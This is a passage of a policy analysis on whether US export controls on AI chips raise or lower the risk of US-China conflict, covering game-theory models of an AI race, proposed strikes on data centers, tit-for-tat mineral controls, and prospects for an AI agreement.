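When the cost is 30, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and end up with 30, although both would have had 60 if they had been careful. When the cost is 40, a country's best choice depends on whether it trusts its rival to be careful. If it does, it prefers to be careful too, because that gives it 60 and accelerating gives it 56. If it expects its rival to accelerate, it still does better by accelerating.

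Abraham and colleagues' main result is similarly that countries tend to race when the benefit of being first exceeds the risks they perceive. When the risks are larger, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, take the more hopeful view that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

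*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a rivalry between the United States and China in which each can sabotage the other. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but in the simplest version each chooses sabotage. Root then adds new weapons made possible by AGI, repeated rounds of play and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. In many other games, repeated play instead helps players cooperate, because each can punish the other later. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control of AI.

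None of these studies treats chip controls as a separate variable. Burdette and Demelash's four variables do not include them. Abraham and colleagues mention export controls as background, but the countries in their basic model choose only how fast to develop AI. Root's summary lists weapons, repeated play, strikes and shared dangers as additions to the simplest game, but not chip controls. One could think of a chip ban as mild sabotage, but a model would have to treat it separately to show whether it makes a strike more or less likely.

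It would also have to drop the assumption that the two countries are identical, since the controls are meant to make them unequal. The effect of that inequality could go either way. With a secure lead, the United States might feel able to slow down. China, facing poor odds, might take more risks to improve them, or it might give up on being first and concentrate on using AI well, as it seems to be doing now.

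RAND has also held hundreds of games with human players for policymakers, business leaders, academics and foreign partners, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. In a 2025 game described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, the players discussed what the US government should do if a Chinese company might reach AGI before an American one. They debated investment, looser energy rules and access to secret data. They also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage. Players who expected a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive American response.

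This supports RAND's finding that the danger comes from beliefs about a lasting advantage. But the players were deciding what Washington should do and were not risking a real war, so their choices are weak evidence of how Xi would act. The mathematical models show which conclusions follow from given payoffs, but nobody knows the real payoffs. Neither method can quantify the chance that the controls will cause an attack.

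### If the United States were the one falling behind

The bargaining model implies that the same argument can favor the controls. If China had bought as many chips as it wanted, it might have overtaken the United States, which would then have been the side tempted to strike first.

Americans already discuss such strikes. In *Superpowers and AGI*, Stokes recommends that officials rehearse deciding whether and how to keep China from building AGI. He also wants the government to be ready to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. The part of his proposal that drew the most attention was the possible bombing of Chinese data centers, which Wilkins (2026) reported on in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Stokes calls this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French technology site Developpez in *Un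 ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. He wants officials to plan for a surprise Chinese breakthrough and isn't calling for strikes now. Iran has already attacked such targets, bombing Amazon data centers in the Persian Gulf in March 2026.

Publishing the proposal may itself have done some harm. The Chinese-language news site 华侨网 condemned it within days in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026). The article acknowledged that a think tank's report isn't government policy but said that open discussion of strikes poisons the atmosphere. It also quoted William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who called it extremely reckless to strike data centers because of how China might use them. Chinese officials who read such proposals have more reason to believe that Washington would use an AI advantage against them.

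Some American analysts reject the fear behind the proposal. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, because American nuclear weapons keep the United States safe. This is Fearon's argument applied to the United States. If it is correct, neither country needs to go to war to avoid falling behind in AI. Stokes himself doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because its owner would still have to turn it into wealth and military power.

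The temptation to strike first is more dangerous in China's case than in the United States'. China's most valuable target is in Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons and which Beijing already wants for other reasons, so fear of falling behind could add to an existing motive for war. The United States has no such existing motive. A US strike on data centers in mainland China would be a direct attack on a nuclear power, and the United States has other ways to slow China down, including the chip controls themselves.

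On the other hand, the United States is more likely to reach AGI first, and RAND considers attacks to preserve a monopoly more likely than attacks to prevent one. The controls could reduce the danger of a US attack by keeping China further behind, because Washington would then not feel forced to choose between bombing data centers and losing its monopoly. If China eventually caught up, the controls would only have postponed that choice. Whether the delay helped would depend on how the two governments used it, for example whether they learned that AGI was less decisive than they had feared.

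### Promises of restraint

Patell and Guest, of the research institutes GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose that the United States reduce the danger by committing not to use AI to threaten the survival of other countries, while still trying to build powerful AI. They argue that this would benefit the United States itself, because even a war it won would be extremely damaging. The idea has some precedent in the Cold War, when the United States at times designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

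Other countries may not believe the promise. A public pledge is normally credible because breaking it would damage the government's reputation. Suppose that damage is worth 10, while the gain from dominating China is worth 100. A government that secretly wants dominance would make the pledge, wait until it has the technology and then break its word. The pledge would be credible only if the damage from breaking it exceeded 100. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, because AI may raise the rewards of aggression far above today's penalties.

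The usual penalties for breaking a promise may also shrink. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to a foreign rival and made the country stronger. Other governments could punish the United States only if they still had the power. Even if one president's promise is sincere, China can't infer from it what the next president will want, and a leader may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach.

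Patell and Guest therefore look for commitments that would be hard to undo. They discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, and changing the rules on who in the government may use powerful AI and for what. The most convincing measures would make an attack on other countries' survival very difficult or impossible, but some depend on technology that does not exist yet. Patell and Guest accept that their proposals would probably not be enough if a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it.

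They are more optimistic about a rival that is unsure of the danger. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 40 percent chance that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would be first to gain such an advantage, and a 50 percent chance that Washington would then use it to threaten China's survival. The danger they perceive is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 percent. If American restraint halves the last estimate to 25 percent, the perceived danger falls to 5 percent, which may be low enough that they would not consider a war.

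Chip controls have the opposite effect. If they raise the chance that the United States gets there first from 50 to 80 percent, the perceived danger in this example rises from 10 to 16 percent. With both the controls and the promise, it is 8 percent. A credible promise could offset the effect of the controls, but the controls may make the promise less credible if Beijing sees them as proof of hostility. Patell and Guest add that a rival may tolerate an American advantage that it expects to be temporary. By that reasoning, controls that leave China a few years behind are safer than controls meant to keep it behind permanently.

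Spreading AI development over many well-protected data centers, as Burdette and Demelash recommend, is another way to discourage an attack, and it requires no trust. An attacker would then be unable to stop development by destroying a few of them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the Cold War for a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defenses against new AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first.

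For chips, this approach means building factories and packaging plants outside Taiwan. Once they can supply most of what American data centers need, attacking Taiwan would no longer do much to slow American AI. Until then, Beijing can use each announcement of a new plant to estimate how long it has left to slow American AI this way.

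## Whether controls set off a spiral of retaliation

Critics of the controls also describe a slower path to war, in which American restrictions provoke Chinese countermeasures, which provoke more restrictions, until the two governments are too hostile to settle a crisis over Taiwan peacefully. China has answered several of the chip rules with controls of its own, mostly on minerals. For the argument to hold, this retaliation would also have to keep growing and eventually change what the two armed forces do.

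### The security dilemma in supply chains

In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less safe, so the other side responds in kind. The classic case is an arms race between two countries that only want to defend themselves. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the danger is greatest when governments can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

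Defensive and offensive preparations are hard to tell apart in supply chains. A government that depends on a rival for something vital can protect itself by producing it at home, but it can then also cut the rival off with less fear of retaliation. New chip factories protect China from American controls, but they would also make it easier for China to withhold minerals from the United States or to withstand sanctions during a war over Taiwan. China has the same difficulty judging the purpose of an American rare earth refinery.

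Washington openly intends the chip controls to keep China's armed forces weaker than they would otherwise be, and Chinese leaders are right to read them that way. The controls are therefore not a pure security dilemma, in which both sides want only safety and misread each other. Better communication could still correct exaggerated fears, such as the belief that the United States wants to stop China's economic growth altogether.

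### Weaponized interdependence

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman coined the term "weaponized interdependence" for coercion through trade and financial networks. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut off a rival. In 2012, for example, the bank messaging service SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks because of European sanctions. The foreign direct product rule uses American chip technology in a similar way.

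A government also needs officials who can find out who is buying what, and laws that let them stop the sale. China has had a hub in rare earths for decades, and refines over 90 percent of the world's supply, but its legal system for controlling exports is more recent. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the accumulation of US controls forced Beijing to "finally get serious" about a system it had been preparing since 2022. He calls that system a mirror image of the American one, because it also restricts particular end uses and applies to goods made abroad.

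China knew it could use minerals as a weapon before the United States restricted chip exports. In September 2010, after Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain near disputed islands, rare earth shipments from China to Japan stopped for about two months, although Beijing denied ordering a ban. China more plausibly learned from the American rules how to turn an informal stoppage into a permanent licensing system.

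Japan responded to the 2010 stoppage by investing in an Australian supplier and reducing its dependence on China. *A Model of the Chip War* (Park 2021) shows why using a chokepoint can weaken it. In an invented example, a buyer pays a monopolist 10 a year. A newcomer could supply the same material for 8, but the buyer would first have to spend 30 to help it start. Switching would save only 20 over ten years, so the buyer stays with the monopolist. If the monopolist's government bans the sale, the buyer has to spend the 30 to stay in business. When the ban ends, the 30 is already spent and the newcomer is still cheaper, so the monopolist must lower its price or lose the customer permanently.

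Park's real example is from 2019, when Japan, the dominant supplier of certain chipmaking materials, restricted their sale to South Korea. Korean companies turned to new suppliers, which weakened Japan's monopoly. In the model, a government can prevent this only if almost every potential supplier cooperates, so controls tend to spread to more companies and countries. The US rule of November 2026, which extended license requirements to five more countries, fits that prediction.

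The model assumes that a newcomer is already good enough to be worth supporting. No company is close to replacing ASML, so the result applies better to AI chips than to the most advanced lithography. It also applies to China's own chokepoint, rare earths and other critical minerals. Triolo expects the US government to spend hundreds of billions of dollars over many years on alternative supplies of them.

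### American steps and Chinese answers

The table pairs China's main export controls since 2023 with the foreign measure that most plausibly prompted each one.

| Foreign step | Chinese step | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2023: Dutch limits on lithography machines | July 3, 2023: licenses for gallium and germanium | 3 days |
| October 17, 2023: second US package of chip rules | October 20, 2023: licenses for graphite | 3 days |
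| December 2, 2024: US package on China's chip production | December 3, 2024: ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | 1 day |
| April 2, 2025: US tariffs on most countries | April 4, 2025: licenses for seven rare earths | 2 days |
| September 29, 2025: US rule on subsidiaries | October 9, 2025: much wider rare earth controls | 10 days |
| No obvious trigger | October 16, 2026: draft controls on 23 AI technologies | – |

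The order of events alone is weak evidence of retaliation, because Washington acts so often that almost any Chinese measure will follow an American one. Triolo counts more than a thousand Chinese firms added to the Entity List since 2022. But three of the six Chinese steps came within three days of a major American one. If major American steps came once a month and China chose its dates independently, the chance of at least three such close matches would be less than 2 percent. American policy therefore very probably influenced when China acted. It is harder to say whether China would have built the same system later anyway.

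Some of China's export restrictions are more clearly a response to US chip controls than others. China requires licenses to export gallium, which is used in radar and power electronics, and germanium, which is used in infrared optics. Its commerce ministry said in 2023 that the requirement was not aimed at any country. But Wei Jianguo, a former vice commerce minister, called it the beginning of China's countermeasures and said more would follow if the technology restrictions continued. The immediate trigger may have been Dutch export limits, which were themselves partly a result of American pressure.

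The clearest case of retaliation came in December 2024. A day after the United States announced new export controls, China banned some exports to the United States alone, while accusing Washington of abusing such controls.

The link to chip controls is much less clear for the export licenses China began requiring for rare earths in April 2025. Triolo presents them as a response to US technology controls, but China announced them two days after President Trump announced new tariffs, together with a matching tariff of its own. The tariffs seem to have determined the date, though the chip controls may help explain why China had a licensing system ready to use.

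China's draft of October 2026 looks least like retaliation. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalog of restricted exports, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). For instance, China would prohibit exporting core technologies for large models trained on sensitive national data. Chinese analysts told the newspaper that China used to import most of its technology and now has some worth protecting. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country. These sources are a state newspaper and a Chinese financial outlet, which would be likely to present it that way. But the draft also appeared at what would have been an odd time to retaliate, because talks with Washington on AI were making progress,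 according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026).

Beijing also retaliates against measures unrelated to AI chips. In August 2026 it tightened controls on drone exports and put six American organizations on a countermeasure list in response to restrictions from the US telecommunications regulator. In China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026), a commerce ministry official calls the package "overall restrained". If Washington lifted the chip controls, the two countries would still have many other trade and technology disputes.

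### The confrontation of 2025

In the fall of 2025 the two governments came closer than ever to a runaway exchange, then reached a truce within weeks:

- September 29: The Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on the subsidiaries of listed companies. Until then a subsidiary could usually buy American goods freely unless it was on the Entity List itself. Under the new rule it needed a license if listed companies owned at least half of it. This extended the controls to thousands of companies at once.
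- September 30: The Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose Chinese parent company was on the list. The government cited mismanagement. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers began to run short of simple chips.
- October 9: China added five rare earths to its list and claimed authority over many foreign products that contain even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It would refuse military buyers in principle and review sales for advanced chipmaking case by case.
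- October 10: Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 percent and controls on "critical software" from November 1.
- October 30: Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed on a truce.
- November 10: The United States suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year, and China suspended its October controls for the same period.

The Chinese commerce ministry named the subsidiaries rule among its grievances on October 12, so it is reasonable to treat the rule as a cause. But China's system came only ten days after the rule, and China had probably spent months drafting its detailed provisions, such as the thresholds for chip generations and the reach over foreign products. The American rule may have prompted China to use a system it had already drafted for other reasons.

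The speed of the exchange supports the critics. Within two weeks, a technical change to ownership rules led to threats against all trade between the two countries. The dispute also drew in the Netherlands and the car industry, which no one in Washington seems to have planned for. Officials who misjudge a response this badly in a trade dispute could also misjudge one in a military crisis.

The outcome supports a different reading, in which the two chokepoints balanced each other. American factories could not run for long without Chinese magnets, and in May 2025 a shortage had already stopped production at a Ford plant in Chicago for a week. Chinese exporters could not easily replace American customers. Each government suspended the measure the other feared most. American officials traded away an export control, though they had long said such controls were not open to negotiation.

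*How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, by Bradford, Li and Waxman, argues that commercial and political pressures inside each country slow the technology race. Domestic politics can also intensify it, since the strongest demands for tighter chip controls in late 2026 came from Congress.

After the truce, the two countries were in balance, but each posed a greater threat to the other than in 2022. China never suspended the export licensing rules it imposed on seven rare earths in April 2025, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) emphasizes, and both governments kept their new rules ready for use.

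The balance is also likely to weaken over time. It works because each country can quickly hurt the other, but both are spending heavily to become less vulnerable. If China learns to make its own advanced chips before the United States learns to refine its own rare earths, or the reverse, the more independent country will have less reason to hold back. Triolo thinks China's mineral controls will restrain American policy toward China for at least a decade. As an early sign, he reports that the Pentagon withdrew an updated list of Chinese "military companies" in February 2026 under pressure from the White House.

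### The truce and the summits of 2026

The truce survived its first year but did not become a lasting agreement. Xi visited the White House on September 24, 2026, and the two governments extended their deal by only two months. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (September 2026) reports that American officials were satisfied with Chinese soybean purchases but complained that rare earth deliveries were falling short.

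On November 9 both governments carried out the extension. China's suspension of its new rare earth controls was extended to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The United States extended the suspension of its rule on subsidiaries to the same date, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The matching dates suggest that each side's restraint is conditional on the other's.

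Washington tested the balance a week later, on November 16, when it issued the rule on remote access to AI chips just before Trump was due in Shenzhen for a summit of Pacific economies. American officials were preparing for a Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The agencies behind the rule knew about the diplomacy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule to the Treasury, whose secretary leads the trade talks with China, and the National Security Council.

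China's immediate response was verbal. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met. The two leaders held hands and hugged briefly, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

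On November 24, eight days after the American announcement, China extended another concession. Its suspension of the December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States would now last until January 27, 2027. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) called this temporary relief and noted that the wider contest over chips and AI remained unresolved.

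China imposed no new restriction in November 2026, even though the American step affected more than a third of the compute available to Chinese companies, by ChinaTalk's spring estimate. Under a strict version of the spiral argument, it would have retaliated then. Beijing may have wanted a smooth summit, or it may be saving its response for the January deadlines. It may also mind less than it says, since a ban on rented Nvidia chips sends more customers to Huawei.

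Earlier controls did not stop diplomacy either. President Biden met Xi five weeks after the October 2022 rules and again four weeks after the October 2023 rules. At the second meeting, they agreed to restore the military contacts that China had cut off after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In 2026, Trump and Xi met three times, and at the September summit they launched a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a safety channel.

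However, meetings are weak evidence that relations are safe. Leaders may meet because a dispute has become dangerous, and a friendly summit in November is little help in predicting a crisis over Taiwan two years later. The meetings also don't show how much better relations would have been without the controls. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts expect the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington to test the détente.

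### A model of two rival economic powers

The most relevant formal model, *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), explains why two powers might restrict trade with each other even though both profit from it. In the model, each power sells inputs, such as chips, to the other. Each uses inputs from both countries to make finished technology, such as AI, which it sells to the rest of the world. Each can also demand money or political concessions from other countries by threatening to cut them off.

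If one power threatens to cut off a country's access to its AI, that country will give up at most what it would lose by relying on the other power alone. The United States can therefore demand more if it makes Chinese technology a worse substitute for its own. In a hypothetical example, a third country buys AI from both powers, and the United States loses 10 in profits by refusing to sell chips to China.

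| Situation | Country's gain from using both | Gain from Chinese AI alone | Most the US can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar products, chips sold to China | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Similar products, chips withheld | 95 | 50 | 45 |
| Different products, chips sold to China | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Different products, chips withheld | 90 | 30 | 60 |

If American and Chinese AI do similar jobs, withholding chips gains the United States 15 in bargaining power at a cost of 10, so it withholds them, which Clayton and colleagues call containment. If they do different jobs, withholding chips gains nothing and still costs 10, so the United States does better by selling them, which Clayton and colleagues call accommodation.

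This implies that containment becomes more attractive as Chinese models get closer to American ones, until the American models offer little that the Chinese ones don't. The motive is bargaining power over third countries, so American assurances that the controls are purely defensive would not remove it. Chinese officials who suspect this motive may be right.

In the model, each government chooses its export restrictions in view of the other's, and they arrive at a level where neither gains by going further, so the model doesn't predict an endless spiral. That outcome resembles the balance of late 2025 more than an arms race. But the governments choose their restrictions only once, so the model can't represent a dispute that gets worse from year to year. It also ends with production and consumption, and neither government has the option of fighting. Park's model does follow events over time,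 but it shows growth in the number of companies and countries subject to controls, not in the risk of war.

### Whether retaliation has reached the military

Through 2025, the dates of large Chinese exercises around Taiwan fit Taiwanese politics much better than they fit US export controls. If controls led to military pressure, such exercises might follow soon after new controls.

| Exercise | Likely occasion | Latest major US chip rule before it |
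|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | None yet |
| April 2023 | Taiwan's president meets the speaker of the US House | October 2022 |
| May 2024 | Inauguration of President Lai Ching-te | October 2023 |
| October 2024 | Lai's National Day speech | October 2023 |
| April 2025 | Lai calls China a "foreign hostile force" | January 2025 |
| December 2025 | US arms sale to Taiwan worth about $11 billion | September 2025 |

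Looser chip policy evidently didn't prevent the December 2025 exercise, which took place during the truce, three weeks after Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

One case fits the critics' view better. In December 2024, about a week after the third package of chip rules, Taiwan reported some 90 Chinese navy and coast guard ships in the region. China did not announce an exercise. But Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, had just returned from a Pacific trip with stops in Hawaii and Guam, which by itself would probably have provoked a response.

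The table lists too few exercises to distinguish no effect from a fairly large one. Washington took six major steps on chips between October 2022 and the end of 2025, counting the AI Diffusion Rule, the H20 restriction and the subsidiaries rule. The 30 days after each step add up to about 15 percent of that period. The table includes five exercises announced in the period, and none falls within those days. If the exercises had nothing to do with the controls, the chance of all five falling outside those days would be 0.85⁵, or 44 percent. If the controls doubled the rate of exercises for a month, the chance would still be 22 percent. The record also can't show whether the controls are causing a slow loss of trust that would matter only in a future crisis.

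Retaliation could also raise the risk of war by weakening American forces. Missile guidance systems contain rare earth magnets, and Triolo doubts that China will ever license sales for US military use. The licenses that China kept in force during the truce cover dysprosium and terbium, which are used in these magnets. A long shortage could slow the replacement of American missiles and improve China's chances in a war over Taiwan. In the bargaining model, better chances in a war let China demand more. The size of the effect depends on how much American arms manufacturers have stockpiled and how soon they can find other suppliers.

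## Whether controls help or hinder a US–China agreement on AI

A US–China agreement to limit dangerous AI could remove one motive for war. If neither country could race ahead in secret, China would have less reason to attack before the United States became too strong. Many supporters of compute governance want such limits anyway, because they fear AI that nobody can control, whoever builds it.

The United States can't impose these limits alone. It can withhold chips without China's consent, but it can't send inspectors into Chinese data centers without it, and Chinese companies already have enough compute to stay within months of the best American models. Supporters and critics of the export controls therefore both need to consider whether the controls make China more willing to accept the limits.

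### Leverage and trust

Supporters of the controls argue that China will accept a pause or shared rules only if continuing to race looks worse. In their view, the controls make a deal more attractive to China by reducing its chance of winning the race. If Washington gave China equal access to chips before a deal, they argue, Beijing would have a good chance of winning and little reason to stop.

Critics answer that a deal also needs trust, since each country would be relying on the other's word for its security. The controls signal hostility, so Chinese leaders may see any American offer as another attempt to hold China back. The controls also enlarge the lead that the United States would have to give up in an equal deal, which would make the deal harder for American politicians to accept.

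An invented example shows how the two arguments fit together. In it, winning the AI race is worth 100 points and losing is worth nothing, but the dangers of hasty AI development take 10 points from each country whoever wins. Without controls, each country has a 50 percent chance of winning. Controls reduce China's chance to 30 percent. A deal to stop racing gives each country 50 points, but China gets nothing if the United States cheats.

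| | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Value of racing to China | 40 | 20 |
| Value of racing to the United States | 40 | 60 |
| How sure China must be that the US will keep an equal deal | 80 percent | 40 percent |
| Would the US prefer an equal deal to racing? | Yes | No |

The controls halve the trust that China needs for an equal deal, but they also make the United States unwilling to share equally. An unequal deal might still suit both. Without controls, the United States would insist on at least 40 out of 100, and China would have to be about 67 percent sure of American good faith even if it got the remaining 60. With controls, the United States would insist on at least 60, and China would have to be 50 percent sure even if it got the remaining 40. If Chinese leaders were 65 percent sure without controls and 60 percent sure with them, a deal would be possible only with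 controls. The controls would prevent a deal if those figures were 85 and 45 percent.

China might also refuse any agreement that kept it in second place. The Chinese government teaches that foreign powers exploited the country for a century because it was technologically backward. The history of arms control offers evidence both for and against such a refusal. The Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, when the United States had several times as many warheads, but the two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than the American and British ones in 1922, but it resented the limit and abandoned the treaty in the 1930s.

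The leverage argument also requires Chinese leaders to believe that they are losing. In July 2026, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage. They expected more American restrictions, which they said would only speed China's self-sufficiency. Some of this may be bravado, but a government that expects to win despite the controls won't concede much to have them lifted.

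### Would lifting the controls restore trust?

Some critics who worry about superintelligence want the US to ease the controls before any negotiation. They think the world may soon need an international pause in AI development, and that hostile steps over AI make a pause harder to arrange.

Supporters reply that countries give up weapons as part of an arms control treaty, not before it. They add that the controls have already harmed US relations with China, and that lifting them would give China the chips without making it forget the past four years. They also see the controls as normal, since governments routinely keep fighter jets, satellite parts and nuclear technology from their rivals.

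Critics answer that leverage is useful only to a government that wants to bargain. President Biden did not impose the controls to obtain a pause, and President Trump has not proposed one. Critics also argue that the United States has plenty of other leverage over China but lacks trust.

They also think that ending a hostile act restores some, but not all, of the lost trust. After Trump announced his tariffs in April 2025, the S&P 500 fell by about 12 percent in four trading days. It rose by 9.5 percent on the day he suspended most of them, although investors knew he might change his mind again. Relations with China have also recovered from worse. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea in the 1950s, and in 2000 Congress granted China permanent normal trade relations.

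The critics consider AI chips less like fighter jets than like oil or steel, which have military uses but many more civilian ones. Governments usually withhold such goods only from pariah states, often as a punishment for aggression. If China already gets part of that treatment in peacetime, it has less to lose by going to war. This argument seems weak for Taiwan, because an invasion would probably bring sanctions far broader than the chip controls.

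Recent experience gives only limited support to the idea that easing controls restores trust. Beijing restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed its sale again in 2025. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese leaders evidently didn't take permission to sell either chip as a promise of lasting supply. The two governments agreed to hold AI talks four months after the H200 rule, but they had also reached a trade truce by then, so the easing may have had little to do with it.

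Much of the disagreement is about how likely an agreement is. Some supporters grant that easing the controls might slightly improve the odds of an agreement but still want them, because a lead would give American developers time for safety work if negotiations never happened. The critics would offer China shared rules first and impose controls only if it refused. A president could do this, but a researcher or campaigner has to take a position on the controls without knowing whether the government will ever make the offer.

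### Whether denial uses up leverage

Critics also claim that a government can't keep bargaining with a product once it has withheld it, because buyers who are cut off build a substitute. Park's model of the chip war gives one reason to expect this: a ban pushes buyers into paying the cost of switching.

The claim fits the H200 fairly well. In *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that China's authorities would rather accept worse chips for a time than depend permanently on a supplier that can cut them off. If so, offering second-tier American chips won't win many concessions from Beijing.

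Chinese companies still want the best US chips. They have smuggled them and rented them abroad on a large scale, and Huawei remains about four years behind Nvidia. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them outdated. The United States therefore has something new to offer every year or two, as long as its chips stay ahead. It has even more to offer in chipmaking equipment, which China can't yet replace.

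An offer of access to chips is also worth less to China if China doubts that the access will last. Suppose steady access to the best chips is worth 100 to China, but relying on it and then losing it would leave China 60 worse off than if it had never had access. With a 20 percent chance of a new cutoff, the offer is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68. With a 50 percent chance, it is worth 20. Washington's changes of course since 2022 may have reduced its leverage as much as denying China the chips did.

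In the fall of 2025, the United States suspended a rule that extended export controls to subsidiaries of listed companies, and China suspended its new rare earth controls in return. Export controls gave Washington leverage in that case, but it used the leverage to get concessions on minerals, not on AI.

Congress could make such trades harder, because the president can't offer Beijing a sale that the law forbids. MacCarthy reports that Nicholas Burns, a former ambassador to China, wants a "complete ban" on advanced chip sales there, and the pending AI Overwatch Act would block sales of the best chips for a time.

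### Conditions for removal

Leverage works better when the other side knows what would end the pressure. In 1979 NATO announced that it would deploy new nuclear missiles in Western Europe and offered to negotiate. Two years later the United States proposed to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own similar missiles. Soviet negotiators walked out when the American missiles began to arrive in 1983, but they returned in 1985. In 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.

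That episode supports the leverage argument, although Soviet policy also changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. It also shows the danger, since the early 1980s were among the tensest years of the Cold War. But Soviet leaders always knew what they could do to get rid of the missiles, while Chinese leaders don't know how to regain access to the best chips, because none of the American chip rules specifies a change in Chinese conduct that would restore it.

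A useful condition is one that China can meet and the United States can check. Reporting the largest training runs and admitting outside auditors might qualify. But supporters of the controls may not want to offer such a bargain. Better safety rules in Chinese laboratories won't satisfy those who object that China is an autocracy, as Dario Amodei does, or that its army will use the chips.

Chinese leaders would also have to believe that Washington would honor its conditions. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying.

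### What Chinese officials and experts say

The Chinese government complains about the controls as part of its AI diplomacy but has kept talking. At the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side objected to American restrictions. After the November 2026 rule on remote access, the foreign ministry said that such practices "run counter to the common understandings" between the two countries, Xinhua reported. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked Washington to return to consultation and cooperation, according to Global Times.

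China sometimes suspends talks over other disputes. In July 2024 it broke off nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. It has so far not broken off talks on AI over the chip controls.

Chinese commentators attack American supporters of the controls more harshly, and Anthropic most of all. On May 14, 2026, while Trump was visiting Beijing, Anthropic published a policy paper describing a scenario in which the United States leads China by 12 to 24 months. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and criticized it for urging tougher measures instead of dialogue. According to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), Liu Shaoshan, of an AI institute in Shenzhen, suspected that Anthropic wanted protection from Chinese open models. Other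 experts are more hopeful. In May 2026, a center at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai wrote that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising".

The best evidence for the trust argument concerns engineers. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) describes a blog post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu that spread widely in September. Liu wrote that he had joined a "cruel arms race" because other companies would carry on without him. He especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and compared that outcome to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Most online comments supported him.

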